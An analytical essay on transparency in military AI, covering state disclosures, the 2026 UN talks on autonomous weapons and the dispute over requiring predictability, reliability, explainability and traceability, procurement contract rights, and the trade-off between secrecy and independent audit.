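Britain stated in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons. That statement is useful because evidence could contradict it, for example the wreck of a British drone that had chosen its own target. The names of 26 suppliers are less informative because they don't show which tools have reached the troops.

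Israel has provided little information on how its targeting systems function, as Marijan notes, though it has argued that it does not use AI to select targets without human involvement. *Black Box Warfare* could study how Israeli personnel respond to a replica of a targeting system, but a replica can't show the real system's error rate in Gaza.

The row on legislatures is unclear for every state, partly because outsiders cannot distinguish a secret report to a committee from no report. A government could remove that doubt by publishing the date and subject of each report while keeping its contents secret.

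Adding up the "yes" entries would produce a misleading ranking, because a policy is much easier to publish than an inquiry into one's own mistake. Marijan cites James Marquardt's argument that powerful states take part in transparency efforts for their own strategic purposes, and notes that even democracies differ in the quality and reliability of what they disclose. A report that embarrasses the state publishing it is therefore better evidence of openness than a statement of principles.

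### The Political Declaration and SIPRI's proposal

International agreements could make such disclosures more regular, but the main one on military AI, the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, mostly provides for transparency to a state's own staff. Its audit clause gives a ministry's inspectors, but not foreign diplomats, a basis for demanding documentation of military AI software. The declaration also asks endorsing states to release appropriate information about how they implement it, but each state decides what is appropriate.

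In 2015, SIPRI proposed that states exchange information with each other on procedures and human control. For the officer's software, a state could disclose that two people must approve each target, that one of them must look at a source from outside the software, and that a lawyer joins them above a certain level of expected civilian harm. Another state that requires only one approval could then ask why its neighbour requires two.

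Such an exchange would describe the rules but not how people follow them in practice. Two officers who each spent 20 seconds on a target would still satisfy the procedure above. To reassure others, a state could add a few yearly figures, such as the median time per decision and the share of proposals that officers rejected, although outsiders would have to trust them.

### The four words in the UN talks

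The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting elements for a possible instrument. Delegations argued over whether the text should require weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

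According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report removes references to all four words, along with a reference to ethical considerations. The group's chair later dated the report's adoption to Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates probably differ because the chair had "stopped the clock", which lets diplomats work past a deadline.

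The four words had appeared in some earlier drafts but not others. The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained none of them, although it included a request that states ensure people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects. A draft from July 2026 included all four. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep them. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links them to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, because a commander must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects in order to limit them.

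United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript whose exact wording is unofficial, records Pakistan's case on 2 September for keeping all four: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The draft required a person to judge from an attack's expected effects whether it would be lawful. Pakistan argued that she can do this only if the weapon behaves predictably, and that her judgment is meaningful only if the weapon does so consistently, which is reliability. It also argued that holding someone accountable afterwards requires traceability and explainability.

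Earlier that morning, Russia had objected that it was unclear what the words meant and how states would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. The objection has some force, given how differently engineers and defence ministries use the same words. In the afternoon session, Britain also said the terms had no distinct legal meaning, according to the United Nations transcript. It did explain that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. That explanation could have served as a first draft of a definition, but Britain preferred to refer only to explainability, which it considered closely related.

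Australia, Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". No weapon is perfectly predictable, so an unqualified requirement might be impossible to meet. But somebody would then have to decide what is adequate, and the chair had already removed "adequate" from the draft because delegations found it ambiguous. A stated test for each type of weapon would avoid both problems, but such tests would be hard to fit into a diplomatic text that covers every autonomous weapon.

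Speakers from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that most of the substance already appeared elsewhere in the text under other names. For instance, the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and bias covered much of reliability. The exception was traceability, so they suggested adding a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned. A log is also easier to check for than an abstract quality, since an inspector can ask to see it.

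On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed terms and added explanations of them, so the deletion came in the last day and a half. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text as a whole, but does not identify who insisted on removing these four words.

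### What the deletion changes

The chair said at a preparatory meeting the following week that the report still requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood" (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The December draft had asked states to ensure that people did understand them. The chair had explained, in the United Nations transcript of 3 September, that understanding is difficult to ensure.

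A state cannot guarantee what its officers understand, but it can measure it. A trial in which officers name the sources for 31 of 40 proposals tests whether they actually understand. A clear manual might be enough to show that they are able to understand, even if none of them has opened it.

If the Utrecht analysis is right, the deletion harms traceability most. The paragraph on internal investigations was the natural place for a duty to keep logs. Russia had wanted to delete that paragraph as interference in domestic affairs, though Pakistan pointed out that it prescribed no particular institution or procedure. The chair then cut it to what he called the essence, so he probably added nothing about logs.

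The loss to outsiders is smaller than the dispute suggests, though, because Britain wanted weapons to be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using them, and a state could have fully met that requirement without telling anyone else. The drafts encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and within the limits of national security. Britain particularly valued this exchange as a way to build international confidence. Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

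The talks also left out much of the military AI already in use. The December draft covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening, so even the strongest version of the text would not have applied to software that only proposes targets, like the officer's.

### Two more years without a promised treaty

The convention's Review Conference ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. It gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed a mandate for negotiations, but the final wording commits states only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer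 robots* (2026)).

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Their frustration is understandable, because most member states had already declared support for negotiations (70 of 128 in September, by Human Rights Watch's count). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block the majority. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

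The text's legal status matters to outsiders because a party to a treaty can formally complain when another breaks it. The content matters at least as much, because a neighbouring state could learn more from a voluntary text with a yearly reporting form than from a binding protocol that required weapons to be "understandable", which it would have no way to check. The new mandate leaves time to agree on such a form and to take up Russia's offer to define the disputed words.

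The conference also failed to review how states implement the convention's existing rules, which Nakamitsu blamed on procedural disagreements. This failure is a poor sign for a reporting form on autonomous weapons.

### What a ministry can demand from its supplier

The company that built a military AI system holds much of the knowledge about it, and a state can't disclose information it doesn't have. Goussac and Boulanin therefore regard procurement as the point at which a ministry can turn a principle into an obligation. They describe six phases, from assessing what the force needs to reviewing what it received. The two that matter most for disclosure are specifying requirements, which the ministry has to make explicit and testable, and signing the contract, which settles what the supplier must deliver and prove and who is responsible for particular failures.

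For the officer's software, a contract might give the ministry these rights:

- to see the results of all the supplier's tests, including the ones that went badly
- to run its own trials, with planted errors, on every major update
- to receive a description of the training data and where it came from
- to keep a working copy of each model version for later investigations
- to hear of any serious fault within a fixed time, including faults that other customers found

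The right to run trials is probably the most valuable, because the supplier can't choose the examples. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that states need an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. That takes staff who know what to ask, and without them a ministry with excellent contractual rights is not much better informed than one without those rights. Goussac and Boulanin list a lack of technical literacy among the obstacles, along with opaque models and commercial sensitivity.

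Contracts also have to cover later versions of the software. Suppliers develop AI in repeated small steps, so a force may buy one version and be running the ninth a year later. If the right to inspect applies only at delivery, it lapses in practice with the first large update.

A confidentiality clause can stop a ministry from showing test results to an outside auditor or a parliamentary committee, even if the ministry itself can inspect everything. The contract should therefore specify who else may see each item, and a reviewer should read that clause as closely as the one on inspection. After Minab, Palantir maintained that it was not responsible for the data behind its software or for finding deficiencies in it. If the public had been able to read how the contract divided those duties, they could have judged whether the Pentagon had assigned anyone to look for deficiencies.

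Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including documentation and testing requirements and figures for acceptable error rates and confidence thresholds. They argue that this would help companies design suitable systems from the start. Even without seeing a contract, outsiders could also ask whether, for example, a 5 per cent error rate was a sensible limit and whether the ministry had enforced it.

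Outsiders can currently see little of how states apply their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up procurement. Goussac and Boulanin found this difficult to establish even after studying policy documents, interviewing officials and holding a closed workshop. States are under strong pressure to move quickly. In January 2026 the head of the US defence department ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Goussac and Boulanin worry that states will shorten procurement by dropping the steps that check compliance with legal and ethical commitments.

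### When secrecy is justified

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Marijan accepts that too much openness about how a system works could show adversaries how to poison its data or interfere with its operation. For example, if an enemy knew which public image collection a supplier used for training, it could upload mislabelled pictures of its own launchers, which the system might then learn from at its next update.

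The hardest cases are figures that civilians and the enemy would both want. Suppose the officer's classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian lorries as launchers. One civilian lorry in ten travels on dirt tracks, and the classifier flags 8 per cent of those lorries, compared with about 0.2 per cent of those on paved roads. An aid organisation that drives on dirt tracks needs to know the 8 per cent figure, but an enemy would learn from it to park launchers on paved roads. If the ministry published only the overall 1 per cent, it would keep that information from the enemy but mislead the aid organisation about its risk.

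The ministry could retrain the classifier, test it again and publish the old figure once it no longer described the software in use. Until then, it could warn aid organisations to keep to paved roads without explaining why. Both steps depend on someone having measured the 8 per cent. An outsider can ask whether the ministry measures errors separately for different surroundings without asking for the results.

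Secrecy also protects a system less over time. An enemy will notice which of its vehicles get hit, and it may recover a drone and take it apart. After a year of fighting, the enemy could know more about the system's weaknesses than the legislature that funded the system.

Commercial secrecy should be treated separately from national security. Suppliers want to keep their source code from competitors, and a ministry can respect that by having inspectors sign confidentiality agreements. But protecting source code doesn't justify withholding trial results from the people who decide whether to use the software. The December draft in the UN talks mentioned national security and proprietary information together as limits on exchanging review practices, which makes it easy for a state to cite one when it means the other.

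### Disclosing less, or to fewer people

States have disclosed some information about weapons that are at least as sensitive as military AI. Marijan points out that some states have disclosed how many nuclear delivery systems they have and roughly how many warheads, and that governments report arms transfers, though inconsistently. These precedents show that states can disclose information about weapons without revealing their designs. They apply only partly to software, because people can count missiles, but an update can change what a drone does overnight without changing how it looks.

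Disclosing procedures instead of designs, as SIPRI suggested, avoids most of the danger of disclosure. But if a state announced that its drones abort when they can't establish their position, it would reassure a neighbour such as Latvia, where two stray drones hit an oil facility, and also tell an enemy that jamming can end an attack. The state could announce the rule but keep secret how much interference triggers it.

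Cleared auditors can examine what the public can't. The ministry lets a few outsiders with security clearance see the logs, the tests and the software, and they publish a conclusion without the details. How much that conclusion is worth depends on arrangements that the public can check:

- who chose the auditors, and who pays them
- whether they picked the cases themselves or received a selection
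- whether they may publish a negative conclusion, and who can edit it
- how many of their requests for access the ministry refused

An audit's findings can depend on who chooses the cases. If 5 per cent of a year's approvals rested on outdated sources, an auditor who drew 60 approvals at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but a ministry that chose the 60 itself could make sure that she found none.

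OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack is a civilian example of such access. The company let outside researchers work at its premises and publish unflattering findings. The incident was already public by then, so the company had less to lose by letting them in. A ministry whose error nobody has noticed has more to lose, so access should be a standing arrangement rather than something granted after a scandal.

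In closed parliamentary scrutiny, a committee of legislators receives secret information and questions officials in private. Unlike an auditor, it can usually threaten to cut a programme's budget. But its members may have no technical training, and the ministry chooses what to present in briefings. A committee with its own security-cleared technical staff could ask for the officers' trial results, the share of wrong proposals they approved and the age of the sources, then have someone check the answers against the logs.

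Committee members who discover a problem may be unable to tell voters what it is. The committee could still publish how many systems it examined, how many of its questions the ministry did not answer and whether it recommended any restriction. If it had asked for the Minab inquiry and the Pentagon had refused, it could have disclosed the refusal without revealing a military secret.
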